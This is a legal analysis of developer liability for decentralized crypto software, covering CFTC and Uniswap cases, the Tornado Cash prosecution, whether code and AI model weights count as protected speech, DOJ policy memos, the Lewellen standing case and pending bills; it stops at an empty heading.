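On 7 September 2023 the CFTC settled with three companies whose protocols, unlike Ooki's, had been decentralized from the start. CFTC (2023) describes what each company offered.

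| Company | Product at issue | How people reached it | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opyn | A token that tracked the square of ether's price, so that the index quadrupled if ether doubled | Opyn's website, among other ways | $250,000 |
| ZeroEx | Tokens from an outside issuer that gave about double exposure to assets such as ether and bitcoin | ZeroEx's trading app, Matcha | $200,000 |
| Deridex | Leveraged contracts on the relative value of two cryptocurrencies | Deridex's website | $100,000 |

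The CFTC's enforcement director, Ian McGinley, said companies had somehow got the idea that smart contracts make unlawful transactions lawful. None of the three firms admitted or denied the allegations, according to InvestmentNews' *CFTC crackdown on DeFi firms' unlawful transactions* (2023).

Opyn had blocked visitors with American internet addresses, but the CFTC found this inadequate because Americans could still get in. Storm's prosecutors made a similar complaint about the tool that kept sanctioned addresses off his website. Ineffective blocking matters more under a duty to register than in a conspiracy case, because the duty doesn't depend on whether the company wanted American customers.

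One commissioner, Summer Mersinger, voted against all three orders. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2023) pointed out that the CFTC had not identified any stolen funds or victims. She asked how a protocol could register under rules the agency had written for centralized companies, and she wanted the agency to consult the public and write suitable rules first.

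Mersinger's most important objection for developers concerned ZeroEx. Its technology let people trade thousands of pairs of digital assets, and most of that trading was outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The company was in trouble because of some leveraged tokens, which outsiders had created. Mersinger asked whether the developer of a lawful protocol should be liable when other people use it unlawfully, whether that liability would last forever, and whether it should require a minimum amount of illegal use.

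These are good questions about the protocol, but ZeroEx also ran Matcha, a trading app. A company that runs such an app can usually decide which tokens it shows, so holding the company responsible for that list is easier to justify than holding it responsible for everything that happens on a blockchain. The order against Opyn is more worrying for authors because the CFTC counted "deploying" the protocol as part of the violation, together with soliciting users to deposit assets in it. Since Opyn settled, no judge decided whether deployment alone would have been enough.

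### Prediction markets and gambling regulators

Prediction markets have since grown much larger, partly because of sports contracts. In the United States, the main dispute is now over whether the federal government or the states regulate them. Kalshi, an exchange registered with the CFTC, argues that federal derivatives law overrides state betting law. In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey told it to stop offering sports contracts to their residents, and Massachusetts sued it that September. Abroad, Polymarket blocked French users from betting in November 2024 after France's gambling regulator began examining it.

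New York still treats the issue as one of licensing. In the People of the State of New York's *Petition* (2026), the state accuses a business of "directly or indirectly" operating an unlicensed sports wagering platform and advertising it to New Yorkers. It asks a court to stop the business from operating without a licence from the state's gaming commission, and to issue an order against the business's principals, agents and employees. Such an order could stop a developer who works for the platform, but it would be much harder to apply to an outsider whose published code the platform uses.

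The petition also relies on the Wire Act, a federal law against sending bets, or information that helps people place them, across state lines. The Act applies only to people in the business of betting, so an author who takes no bets would have a good defence to a direct charge, even if "information" were read to include code.

All of these actions are against operators rather than people who only wrote or published a protocol. Many states and countries regulate betting, so a lesser-known case against an author may exist. In the best-known disputes, though, regulators have had a company to pursue and have not needed to test whether an author is liable.

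### Scam tokens on Uniswap

The clearest rulings in favour of developers come from a civil case about Uniswap, a permissionless exchange on Ethereum. Anyone can list a new token there by putting some of it in a pool with an established token such as ether. The pool sets the price with the formula *x* × *y* = *k*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two tokens and a trade leaves *k* unchanged.

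Suppose an issuer starts a pool with 100 ETH and 1,000,000 new tokens, so *k* is 100,000,000. A buyer pays in 10 ETH. Ignoring fees, the pool must now hold 100,000,000 ÷ 110, or about 909,091 tokens, so the buyer receives the other 90,909. The purchase also raises the price, because the pool now holds more ether per token.

In a "rug pull", the issuer then withdraws everything from the pool, including the buyer's 10 ETH. The buyer still has 90,909 tokens but can no longer exchange them for anything. Scammers also use "pump and dump" schemes, in which an issuer secretly keeps a large supply of the token, promotes it heavily and sells at the peak.

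Six people who had lost money on such tokens could not find out who had issued them, so they sued the developer Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three investment firms. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, Judge Failla (2023) dismissed the whole complaint, about a year before she refused to dismiss the charges against Storm. She assumed for the sake of argument that the tokens were securities.

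The buyers first argued that every trade was a contract with Uniswap's developers, which they could cancel because the developers were running an unregistered exchange. Failla replied that the developers had written general code that worked the same way for every pool and that people could use lawfully, for example to trade ether for a token that tracks bitcoin. The issuers were responsible for the scams, and one of them had written a token that buyers couldn't sell. She wrote that it "defies logic" to make the drafter of a platform's code liable under that law for someone else's misuse of it.

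The buyers also argued that the developers were sellers of the tokens. Under a Supreme Court ruling, a seller is someone who passes ownership to the buyer, or who successfully solicits the purchase for financial gain. Failla found that the developers had done neither.

She treated the protocol and the website as separate throughout. Uniswap Labs had removed some tokens from its site, but people could still trade them on the protocol by other routes. She suspected that the company had separated the two on purpose, but was reluctant to hold people liable for designing a platform that stays outside the securities laws. Orrick had been much less forgiving of a design apparently meant to avoid regulation. The Ooki token holders could still change the whole protocol, which helps explain the difference.

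The buyers compared Uniswap to a self-driving car with a dangerous flaw. Failla thought it was more like a self-driving car that someone uses to rob a bank. Her comparison fits a claim about who sold the tokens, but it is less persuasive as a general defence of the design. Rug pulls depend on features the developers chose, such as letting anonymous issuers withdraw their deposits at any time.

On 26 February 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the lower court's decision on the federal claims in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). The judges agreed that the developers never owned the tokens in the pools. They compared the smart contracts to the systems that carry out trades on a stock exchange, which is not liable for every fraudulent share traded there. They considered Adams's social media posts praising the protocol's safety too remote from anyone's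 decision to buy a particular scam token. The ruling is a summary order, so it does not bind later courts.

The appeals court sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who had wrongly thought she could decline to hear them. The buyers then rewrote their complaint to accuse Uniswap Labs and Adams of aiding and abetting fraud, among other wrongs. Failla dismissed it permanently on 2 March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026) reports. As of 5 March, the buyers could still appeal, according to CryptoSlate (2026).

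Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* (2026) explains the judge's reasons. For aiding and abetting, the buyers had to show that the defendants actually knew about the frauds and gave them substantial help. Social media warnings that scams were common did not show that the defendants knew about these particular frauds. The unjust enrichment claim failed because the buyers did not allege that the defendants had collected any fees at the time. Uniswap's code included a switch that could divert part of each trading fee away from liquidity providers, but nobody had turned it on. The consumer protection claims failed partly because the issuers, rather than the defendants, had caused the losses.

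National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) reports that complaints Uniswap received after the buyers had lost their money could not prove it had known about the fraud early enough to have knowingly helped the scammers. Failla also held that running a marketplace with many honest users does not substantially help the dishonest ones, just as WhatsApp does not substantially help a drug dealer who arranges a sale on it. Failing to act counts as help only if the defendant intended to assist the fraud or recklessly ignored a duty to act.

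These rulings may be consistent with Failla's decision to let the case against Storm go to trial. Prosecutors alleged that Storm agreed with his partners to commit crimes, while the buyers did not plausibly connect Uniswap's developers to any particular fraud.

Uniswap Labs has not entirely escaped liability either. In September 2024, it paid the CFTC $175,000 to settle charges over leveraged tokens that Americans could trade through its website. The alleged violation was offering a regulated product without registering, so the CFTC did not have to connect the company to anyone's fraud.

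## Is publishing code or model weights protected speech?

Since the 1990s, programmers have argued that the First Amendment protects them because code is speech. American courts have usually treated publishing readable source code as speech, but they have let governments restrict programs because of what the programs do. That distinction has not helped Roman Storm so far. It may help developers who publish AI model weights even less, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

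### Coverage and scrutiny

The slogan "code is speech" merges the question of whether the First Amendment covers an activity with the question of how strictly a court then reviews a law that restricts it. People can win on the first question and still lose the case. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that a man who burned his draft card in protest was expressing himself, but upheld his conviction.

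How strict the review is depends mostly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message.

| Situation | What the government must show | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The First Amendment does not apply | A rational reason for the law | The law survives |
| It applies, and the law is content-neutral | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no greater burden on speech than that interest requires | The law often survives |
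| It applies, and the law is content-based | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | The law usually falls |

Courts are also especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before publication, such as a requirement to get a licence. An official who can refuse or delay permission may never have to prove that the speech would do harm. A law that punishes people after they publish is not a prior restraint, though it can still violate the First Amendment.

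### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules treated encryption software as a controlled item, so he needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the code and the academic paper that described it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

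Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. It distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The panel considered source code expressive because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work, and it held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It gave no opinion on object code. Later that year the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, so the opinion has no legal force, although judges still cite it.

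In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, without asking how people used the code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court said intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

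The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted online the source code and object code of a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. A federal copyright law bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers speak to each other through code, but it upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny because Congress had targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, and "that functional capability is not speech". The court also said that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer and only sometimes protects a program's messages to an ordinary user.

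So of the three, only *Corley* both remains in force and decided whether a restriction was valid, and the person who had published the code lost.

### The New Jersey gun-file case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped supplying the files to the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to distribute "digital instructions" that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The ban applies to files sent to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged the ban.

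The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), writing for all three judges, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts cannot assume it does, because code always has a function. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of code the law restricts communicates ideas.

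She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, reasoning that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank. She thought code was more like a navigation chart. An earlier court had likened an aeronautical chart to a compass, a technical product that people rely on, and had contrasted it with a book about mushrooms.

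Krause listed five indicators that a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how the person who wrote it or uses it interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

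The plaintiffs' complaint failed for two reasons. First, it did not identify which files the law restricted. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey ban does not cover, and "files concerning" the pistol might have been about its history. Second, the plaintiffs said little about why the restricted files were expressive. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what any particular file conveyed or how people used it. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add those details, but they declined.

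The court therefore never decided whether New Jersey's ban would survive intermediate or strict scrutiny, so the title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates the ruling. Everytown, a gun-control group, had filed a brief supporting the state. A better complaint, for instance one showing that engineers read, discuss and modify a particular design, might well have established that the First Amendment covered the code.

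The indicators are still hard to apply when an engineer can study a design file and someone else can use the same file to print a gun. Krause did not say how much study is enough for the First Amendment to apply, so publishers will often have to guess in advance whether it does.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (No. 26-184). Their lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) raises two questions: whether a New Jersey court could keep the lawsuit after the Fifth Circuit had held that its transfer from Texas was unlawful, and whether the First Amendment covers communicative code in itself or only when there are further signs of expression.

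They argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits have split over when to consider what a program does. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Junger* decision, a court first accepts that the code is speech, so the state always has to justify its law, and the code's function matters only in deciding whether the restriction is justified. Under Krause's approach in the Third Circuit, function can prevent the First Amendment from applying at all, so the state may not have to justify its law.

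Blackman and Flores also claim a broader consensus against the Third Circuit. They cite *Corley* and *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit said that other appeals courts agreed that code was speech. But the government had conceded the point in *Green*, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit denied protection to some communication through code. The conflict with *Junger* is clearer, since Krause openly rejected its reasoning. Two weeks after her decision, a federal judge in Florida relied on her five indicators to deny temporary relief in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, because the complaint lacked the facts needed to apply them.

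Even so, the case may be poorly suited to settling the disagreement. The plaintiffs never made clear which of their files the ban covers, and the justices could uphold the dismissal for that reason alone. They could also take the case only to settle the dispute between the Texas and New Jersey courts.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response on 24 September 2026, which suggests at least one of them was interested, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

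### Storm's free-speech defence

Storm argued before his trial that prosecutors were punishing him for publishing code. On 26 September 2024 Judge Failla said that she could not accept this account at such an early stage, but that the jury would acquit him if it accepted it. CoinDesk (2024) quotes her as saying that "the functional capability of code is not speech" for First Amendment purposes, which closely follows the Second Circuit's wording in *Corley*. She also found that the government had a substantial interest at stake, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny.

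Coin Center replied that *Corley* was out of date. It relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling drug marketers data about doctors' prescriptions. The Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Coin Center argued that if dry prescription records get strong protection, so should software that gives people privacy.

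The argument has some force, because the Supreme Court has never adopted *Corley*'s distinction between function and expression. But Krause considered the same passage from *Sorrell* in the gun-file case and found it was not part of the holding. In her reading, Vermont lost because it tried to suppress marketing messages it disliked. People also buy prescription records to learn what is in them, while most mixer users never look at the code. Coin Center itself concedes that neither court expressly overruled *Corley*, and a trial judge in New York has to follow it until one does.

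Storm's supporters want courts to abandon *Corley*, while Defense Distributed's lawyers cite it as support. The case helps publishers because it held that the First Amendment covers code, but it also hurts them because it applied only intermediate scrutiny, which makes restrictions on code easier to uphold.

After the verdict, Storm renewed his First Amendment defence in a motion for acquittal. The Rage reports that he argued the criminal laws, as prosecutors had applied them, could not survive constitutional scrutiny because they would effectively criminalize publishing decentralized software. He also accused prosecutors of attacking his message, as one had told jurors that when the defence said "privacy", it really meant "hiding money for criminals". He proposed a less restrictive alternative, in which Tornado Cash users would keep their own records and submit them to cryptocurrency exchanges.

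According to L33tz, prosecutors answered that the case was about how the code worked, not what it expressed. They said their interests in fighting money laundering and enforcing sanctions were unrelated to suppressing speech. They added that if alternatives like Storm's were enough to defeat a prosecution, the government could never enforce these laws against large-scale launderers.

In their reply of 12 December 2025, Storm's lawyers called the government's interest in prosecuting launderers "true but irrelevant", because Storm had not laundered anything (L0la L33tz, *This Is Not How The First Amendment Works*). They also argued that all software performs a function, so a rule that removes protection from functional code would remove it from all code. But the free-speech argument does not seem to have been their priority, since it came at the end of the reply (Inner City Press, 2026).

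The complaint about Storm's message is the weakest part of his defence. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use a defendant's words as evidence of intent, and they may also dispute what those words meant. The proposed alternative is not very convincing either, because it relies on thieves to record their own thefts honestly.

The lawyers' point about function is better because it shows why a court should ask which of Storm's acts the government punished, not whether his code did anything. Publishing the source code is far easier to describe as speech than paying to host a website is. The verdict form does not show which acts the jury relied on. This could matter on appeal because, under *Stromberg v. California* (1931), a conviction generally cannot stand if the jury may have based it on protected speech alone. Prosecutors could respond that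 nobody asked the jury to convict Storm merely for publishing.

According to Baydakova, Failla indicated at the April 2026 hearing that she would not discuss the constitutional issues. If she leaves the conviction in place, the Second Circuit may have to decide whether *Corley* is still good law.

### Does protection end where a developer acts for users?

In April 2026 Coin Center proposed a different dividing line in *Software is Speech* (Van Valkenburgh and Pieper, 2026). The paper argues that writing and publishing software is speech, however useful the software is, and that the government may require a licence only from someone who acts for users by holding their money, controlling their affairs or making decisions for them. Keeping a key that can redirect users' funds may put a developer over that line, though keeping one that allows only limited bug fixes may not.

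Van Valkenburgh and Pieper base this on *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser and tried to stop him publishing investment newsletters, but he won in the Supreme Court. They quote a passage that says someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" is practising a profession, while a publisher who gives every reader the same advice is not.

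The passage has limited authority because it comes from Justice White's separate opinion, which only two other justices joined. The majority ruled for Lowe because the statute exempted genuine publications, so it did not need to decide what the First Amendment required. The government can also cite *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which the Second Circuit decided a year before *Corley*. The court denied First Amendment protection to a program that told customers when to trade currency futures, because the seller meant them to follow its signals automatically. It did so even though the seller neither held customers' money nor tailored its advice to them.

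The principle is appealing because it matches the usual reason for licensing brokers and banks: customers trust them with money or decisions. It also avoids the difficult task of sorting code into functional and expressive kinds. Van Valkenburgh and Pieper point out that anyone can turn source code into machine code in seconds with a single command. A ban on the machine code would therefore barely slow an expert, but would shut out ordinary users. They compare such a ban to protecting religious speech only in Latin.

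Their main comparisons are less persuasive. They liken a developer to a composer whose music an orchestra plays, or to someone who writes a recipe. But a cook reads the recipe and decides what to do at each step, while most people who run a program never see its instructions. The Second Circuit made a similar point in *Corley* when it said that a moment of human action, such as a click, does not turn a program's function into speech.

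They also say that deploying a smart contract is no different from posting its code on a website or printing it in a book. They are right that the network's computers execute the code, not the developer. But unlike a printed copy, a deployed contract has an address that can receive and hold money. A court could treat printing the code as speech and deploying it as putting a machine into service.

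A rule based only on whether a developer acts for users would also fail to cover many dangerous products. Neither the author of a computer virus nor a company that publishes files for untraceable guns acts on anyone's behalf. The government regulates makers of cars and medicines because their products can hurt people, whether or not the makers are anyone's agent. Van Valkenburgh and Pieper would still let the authorities punish fraud and similar wrongs after publication, but they would not let the government require a licence or order changes to software in advance when developers only publish and maintain it. That limit is hard to defend for a program used mainly to cause serious harm.

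The line fits Storm's case only partly. It would protect developers of immutable pools from a duty to register, but registration was no longer at issue by the time of his trial. The remaining issue is punishment after the fact, and an argument against licensing does not directly apply to that.

### How model weights differ from source code

In early 2024 a US Commerce Department agency asked for comments on AI models whose weights are widely available. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the source code cases and warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

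Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered in Lawfare that those cases do not extend to weights. Judges protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other. A typical model's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and they are used mainly to make a machine do something. He compared the short program that creates a toy model with that model's weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

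One objection is that weights are scientific data. Nobody can read weights at a glance, but the same is true of the raw output of a DNA sequencer, and publishing that output looks like scientific communication. Rozenshtein replies that such data mainly describes the world, whereas people mainly use weights to run a model.

That is true of most users, but some researchers study the weights themselves to find out how models work or to check another group's results. This resembles the evidence in *Bernstein* that cryptographers used source code for peer review. Kerr's argument about the bank robbery, which Rozenshtein also uses, is an objection to this comparison. People can learn about any object by studying it, including a padlock they take apart, but that does not make handing over a padlock speech. A researcher would have a stronger claim if they showed that publishing the weights communicates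 something further, such as the evidence for a paper's conclusions.

Another objection comes from *Corley*. Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided treating the transmission of object code as protected expression. But Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that both source code and object code are speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. If she is right, the difficulty of reading weights may not settle whether they are speech, at least in New York. Weights would still be a harder case than object code, because they are not a machine translation of readable code that a person wrote.

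Van Valkenburgh and Pieper write about cryptocurrency, but their claim that information is speech in any form would seem to cover weights too. Their practical argument does not apply to weights, because compiling a program takes seconds, whereas training a large model takes a great deal of data, hardware and money. A ban on publishing weights could therefore keep most people from obtaining a model even if its developer had published all the training code. Such a ban would burden publishers more than a ban on compiled programs, but it would also be easier to defend, since the government could argue that it serves a real purpose and leaves scientists free to publish their papers and source code.

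Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, someone might release weights mainly as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, although he thinks the government would still win if its restriction passed intermediate scrutiny. Second, a restriction might interfere with a right to use AI models, just as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights even if its object code is not speech. He doubts this would often matter, because most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud. But these are not equivalent for people who want to run a model privately or alter it, because a company can withdraw or change a cloud model and its users must send it their data.

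Under the Third Circuit's approach, the result would probably depend on who released the weights and why. A university group that publishes weights so others can test a paper's claims has a reasonable argument for First Amendment coverage, while a company that releases a file for phone makers to install has a weaker one, even if the two files are technically similar.

Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, courts would still have to decide how strictly to review limits on publishing them. The government would probably argue that a limit on models that can help build biological weapons is content-neutral because it targets a capability, as the DVD law did. A developer could reply that the danger lies in the information the model gives people, which makes the limit look more content-based. A ban on models that express particular political opinions would be content-based on almost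 any view. If developers needed a licence to publish weights, they could argue that the requirement was a prior restraint, as Bernstein did.

### Why publishers can still be liable

People commit many crimes, such as fraud and conspiracy, largely through words. The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. A developer who writes a program for a gang as part of a plan to steal money therefore cannot avoid a conspiracy charge by pointing out that programming is expressive.

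Krause similarly argues that a law against distributing viruses or ransomware is not unconstitutional just because it restricts programmers. She adds that the First Amendment does not fully protect manufacturers from lawsuits when defective code in their products causes damage.

Even Van Valkenburgh and Pieper accept that victims and regulators can act against a publisher who misrepresents what a tool can do and harms its users. If a developer says nobody can change a mixer but secretly keeps a key and uses it to take deposits, the false statement and the theft are wrongful whether or not the code is speech.

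The law is less clear on claims over honest mistakes. The mushroom book in Krause's comparison was an encyclopaedia, and readers who relied on it became seriously ill. When they sued, the court refused to treat the book's ideas as a defective product, but it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, whose makers other courts had held liable. If someone sues over harm from an open-weight model, the two sides may well argue about whether the model is more like the encyclopaedia or the charts.

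Free speech protections can also affect what mental state a prosecutor has to prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish someone for making threats unless the person was at least reckless about how others would take the words, because a lower standard might deter lawful speech. Code publishers could make a similar argument against a law that punished them for negligence, and Storm's lawyers said the government's evidence amounted to "a negligence theory". But conspiracy to launder money already requires more than recklessness, so the argument would be more useful against a new law with a lower standard than against the charges Storm faces.

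## Can a developer get legal protection in advance?

A developer of non-custodial software who fears prosecution can ask prosecutors, a court or Congress for protection in advance. As of early December 2026, none of them gives American developers much security. The Justice Department has narrowed what it will charge, but it can change that policy at any time. A judge in Texas declined to decide whether one developer's planned software would be legal, and the Senate blocked a bill that would have protected many such developers. The EU leaves fully decentralized services outside its licensing rules, but their developers can still face criminal charges.

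### What the Justice Department has promised

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, sent prosecutors a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". He wrote that the Justice Department would stop targeting exchanges, mixers and offline wallets "for the acts of their end users or unwitting violations of regulations". He also told prosecutors in digital asset cases not to bring Section 1960 charges over a missing state licence or federal registration unless they had evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully violated it.

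The memo did not limit charges under route (C), which covers moving money one knows to be criminal. Prosecutors in Storm's case therefore dropped only the accusation that he had failed to register. They told the court that the rest of the prosecution was "consistent with the letter and spirit" of the memo, according to *Opening Brief of Appellant Michael Lewellen* (Norris, Wenthold and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of a Texas developer who is challenging the department's reading of Section 1960.

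Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further on 21 August 2025, about two weeks after the jury convicted Storm. He told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not approve new route (C) charges against a third party if the software was truly decentralized, only automated transactions between users, and gave the third party no custody or control of users' assets.

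This was a larger concession than Blanche's because it covered the kind of charge Storm had just been convicted of. But it applied only to new cases, and Galeotti did not rule out other charges where there was criminal intent. Prosecutors still plan to retry Storm on the two deadlocked counts.

The remark about code is also narrower than it sounds. Storm's prosecutors relied on much more than his code, and they would probably deny that Tornado Cash only automated transactions between users.

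Neither promise binds a later administration. Blanche wrote that his limit on registration charges "is not required by law, but is being imposed as a matter of discretion", so a new attorney general could withdraw it with another memo. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, so they could charge a developer over a December 2026 launch as late as December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. If the developer kept running a website for the software, the deadline could be later.

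A defendant can sometimes avoid conviction by showing that a responsible official had said the conduct was legal. Blanche's memo is a poor basis for that defence because he described a choice about enforcement and did not change the department's reading of the law. Galeotti came closer to describing the law, but his statement covered only developers without ill intent, and a prosecutor who brings charges will usually claim to have evidence of ill intent.

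### Why a court would not rule on Pharos

Michael Lewellen, whom Norris and colleagues represent, has written Pharos, a program for raising money for charity and other causes. He wanted a judge to settle the legal question before he launched it.

Suppose an animal shelter wants to raise 50 ETH by 1 June. Donors send ether to a smart contract, which holds it until the deadline. If donations reach 50 ETH, the contract pays the shelter, minus a fee for Lewellen. Otherwise, it returns the donors' money. Economists call this an assurance contract, and it usually needs a trusted intermediary to hold the donations. Pharos replaces the intermediary with an immutable smart contract, so Lewellen could not take or redirect the money. Pharos also hides donors' addresses from the public.

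Lewellen plans to promote Pharos and pay for a website where people can set up campaigns. He says he could not comply with the rules for registered money transmitters because the privacy features would prevent him from identifying donors.

Lewellen has good reason to worry under Judge Failla's reading of Section 1960, which does not require control of the money. Like Storm, he would run a website for software that moves other people's money. His income would depend more directly on transfers than Storm's did, since he would take a fee from every successful campaign. The main difference is what each man knew about criminal users. Lewellen has no users yet, and he says he will not knowingly move criminal funds.

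He sued in January 2025, asking the court to declare that his business would be legal and to bar the government from prosecuting him for it. Federal courts do not give general legal advice, so he first had to show standing, meaning a real or threatened injury that a court can remedy. Someone who sues before breaking a law has to show a credible threat of prosecution.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed *Lewellen v. Bondi* on 25 March 2026 because Lewellen had not shown such a threat. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor accepted that the Storm and Samourai Wallet prosecutions also involved non-custodial technology, but wrote that "similarity of the tools does not establish similarity of conduct". He described the core conduct in those cases as money laundering, whereas Lewellen planned to run a business and said he would not knowingly transfer criminal money.

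That description fits the indictments better than the outcomes, because prosecutors in both cases had obtained convictions only under Section 1960. O'Connor could still say that those convictions involved money the defendants knew was criminal. But prosecutors in both cases had also originally charged failure to register, which is the charge Lewellen fears most and does not require any of the money to be criminal.

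O'Connor also relied on Blanche's memo, saying that the department had promised not to pursue "the exact scenario over which Lewellen brought this suit". The memo therefore hurt Lewellen's case without giving him a right he could enforce later. If a future attorney general withdraws the memo, Lewellen could still face charges for software he released while it was in force.

It is also doubtful that the memo covers Lewellen's case. Blanche ruled out charges for "unwitting" violations, but Lewellen has told a federal court that he knows how the department reads the law and does not intend to register. His lawyers argue that prosecutors could call this a knowing and wilful violation. He could reply that he is not wilfully breaking a duty he honestly believes does not apply to him. But his lawsuit gives prosecutors written evidence that he had thought about the requirement.

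Lewellen appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the Tornado Cash sanctions, and his lawyers filed their opening brief on 1 July 2026. By then Blanche was acting attorney general and had become the defendant. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Norris and colleagues argue that standing depends on the facts when a lawsuit begins, and Blanche issued his memo about three months after this lawsuit began. O'Connor had acknowledged the timing in a footnote and said the memo was consistent with his view that there had been no credible threat at the start. That claim is hard to reconcile with the memo, in which Blanche criticized the previous administration for regulating cryptocurrency through prosecutions and announced a change.

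Their other main argument is that the government refused to promise not to prosecute. It told O'Connor that it "cannot disclaim an intent to prosecute" because it had no information about Pharos. But Lewellen had described the software in detail, and a court considering a motion to dismiss must assume his factual claims are true. The brief cites Fifth Circuit decisions that give such refusals "heavy weight", even when the government has never enforced the law against anyone similar.

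These are good arguments for letting the case continue, particularly because the threshold for a credible threat is low. Galeotti's speech may help the government, since Pharos seems to fit his description of software that prosecutors will leave alone. But the speech also came after Lewellen sued, and it is no more binding than the memo.

Even if Lewellen wins the appeal, the case will probably return to O'Connor, who has not decided what "money transmitting" means. A favourable ruling after that would protect Lewellen's plan for Pharos, and other developers could cite it, but judges in New York would not have to follow it. O'Connor dismissed the case without prejudice, so Lewellen can sue again if the threat of prosecution grows.

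### Bills that would require control

Congress could give developers firmer protection by changing the definition of a money transmitter. On 12 January 2026, U.S. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (BRCA) to clarify how money transmission laws apply to "non-controlling" developers and service providers.

A developer is non-controlling under the bill if, in the normal course of operations, they have neither the legal right nor the ability to carry out transactions with users' assets without someone else's approval. Such a developer would not count as a money transmitter solely for writing, publishing, or maintaining software, or for giving customers tools to hold their own assets.

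The operator of a custodial mixer such as Bitcoin Fog would clearly fail this test. Lewellen would probably pass it. So would Samourai's founders, because their server could not complete a mix until every participant approved it. The test is harder to apply to Tornado Cash's developers for the period before May 2020. They could have released other people's money by misusing their operator permission, but doing so was not part of normal operations.

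In February 2026, Representatives Scott Fitzgerald, Ben Cline and Zoe Lofgren introduced the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, which would limit Section 1960 to people who control other people's money. This is more direct than the BRCA's protection for a particular group of developers because it would add to the criminal statute the control requirement that Failla refused to read into it.

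Neither bill would legalize laundering. A developer who agreed with thieves to hide their money could still face a conspiracy charge, and the sanctions laws would still apply. Mainly, the bills would require prosecutors to prove one of those more demanding charges against a developer who never controlled the money. Prosecutors could no longer rely on Section 1960 when a jury was unsure about conspiracy, as Storm's was.

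### How the CLARITY Act treated controlled protocols

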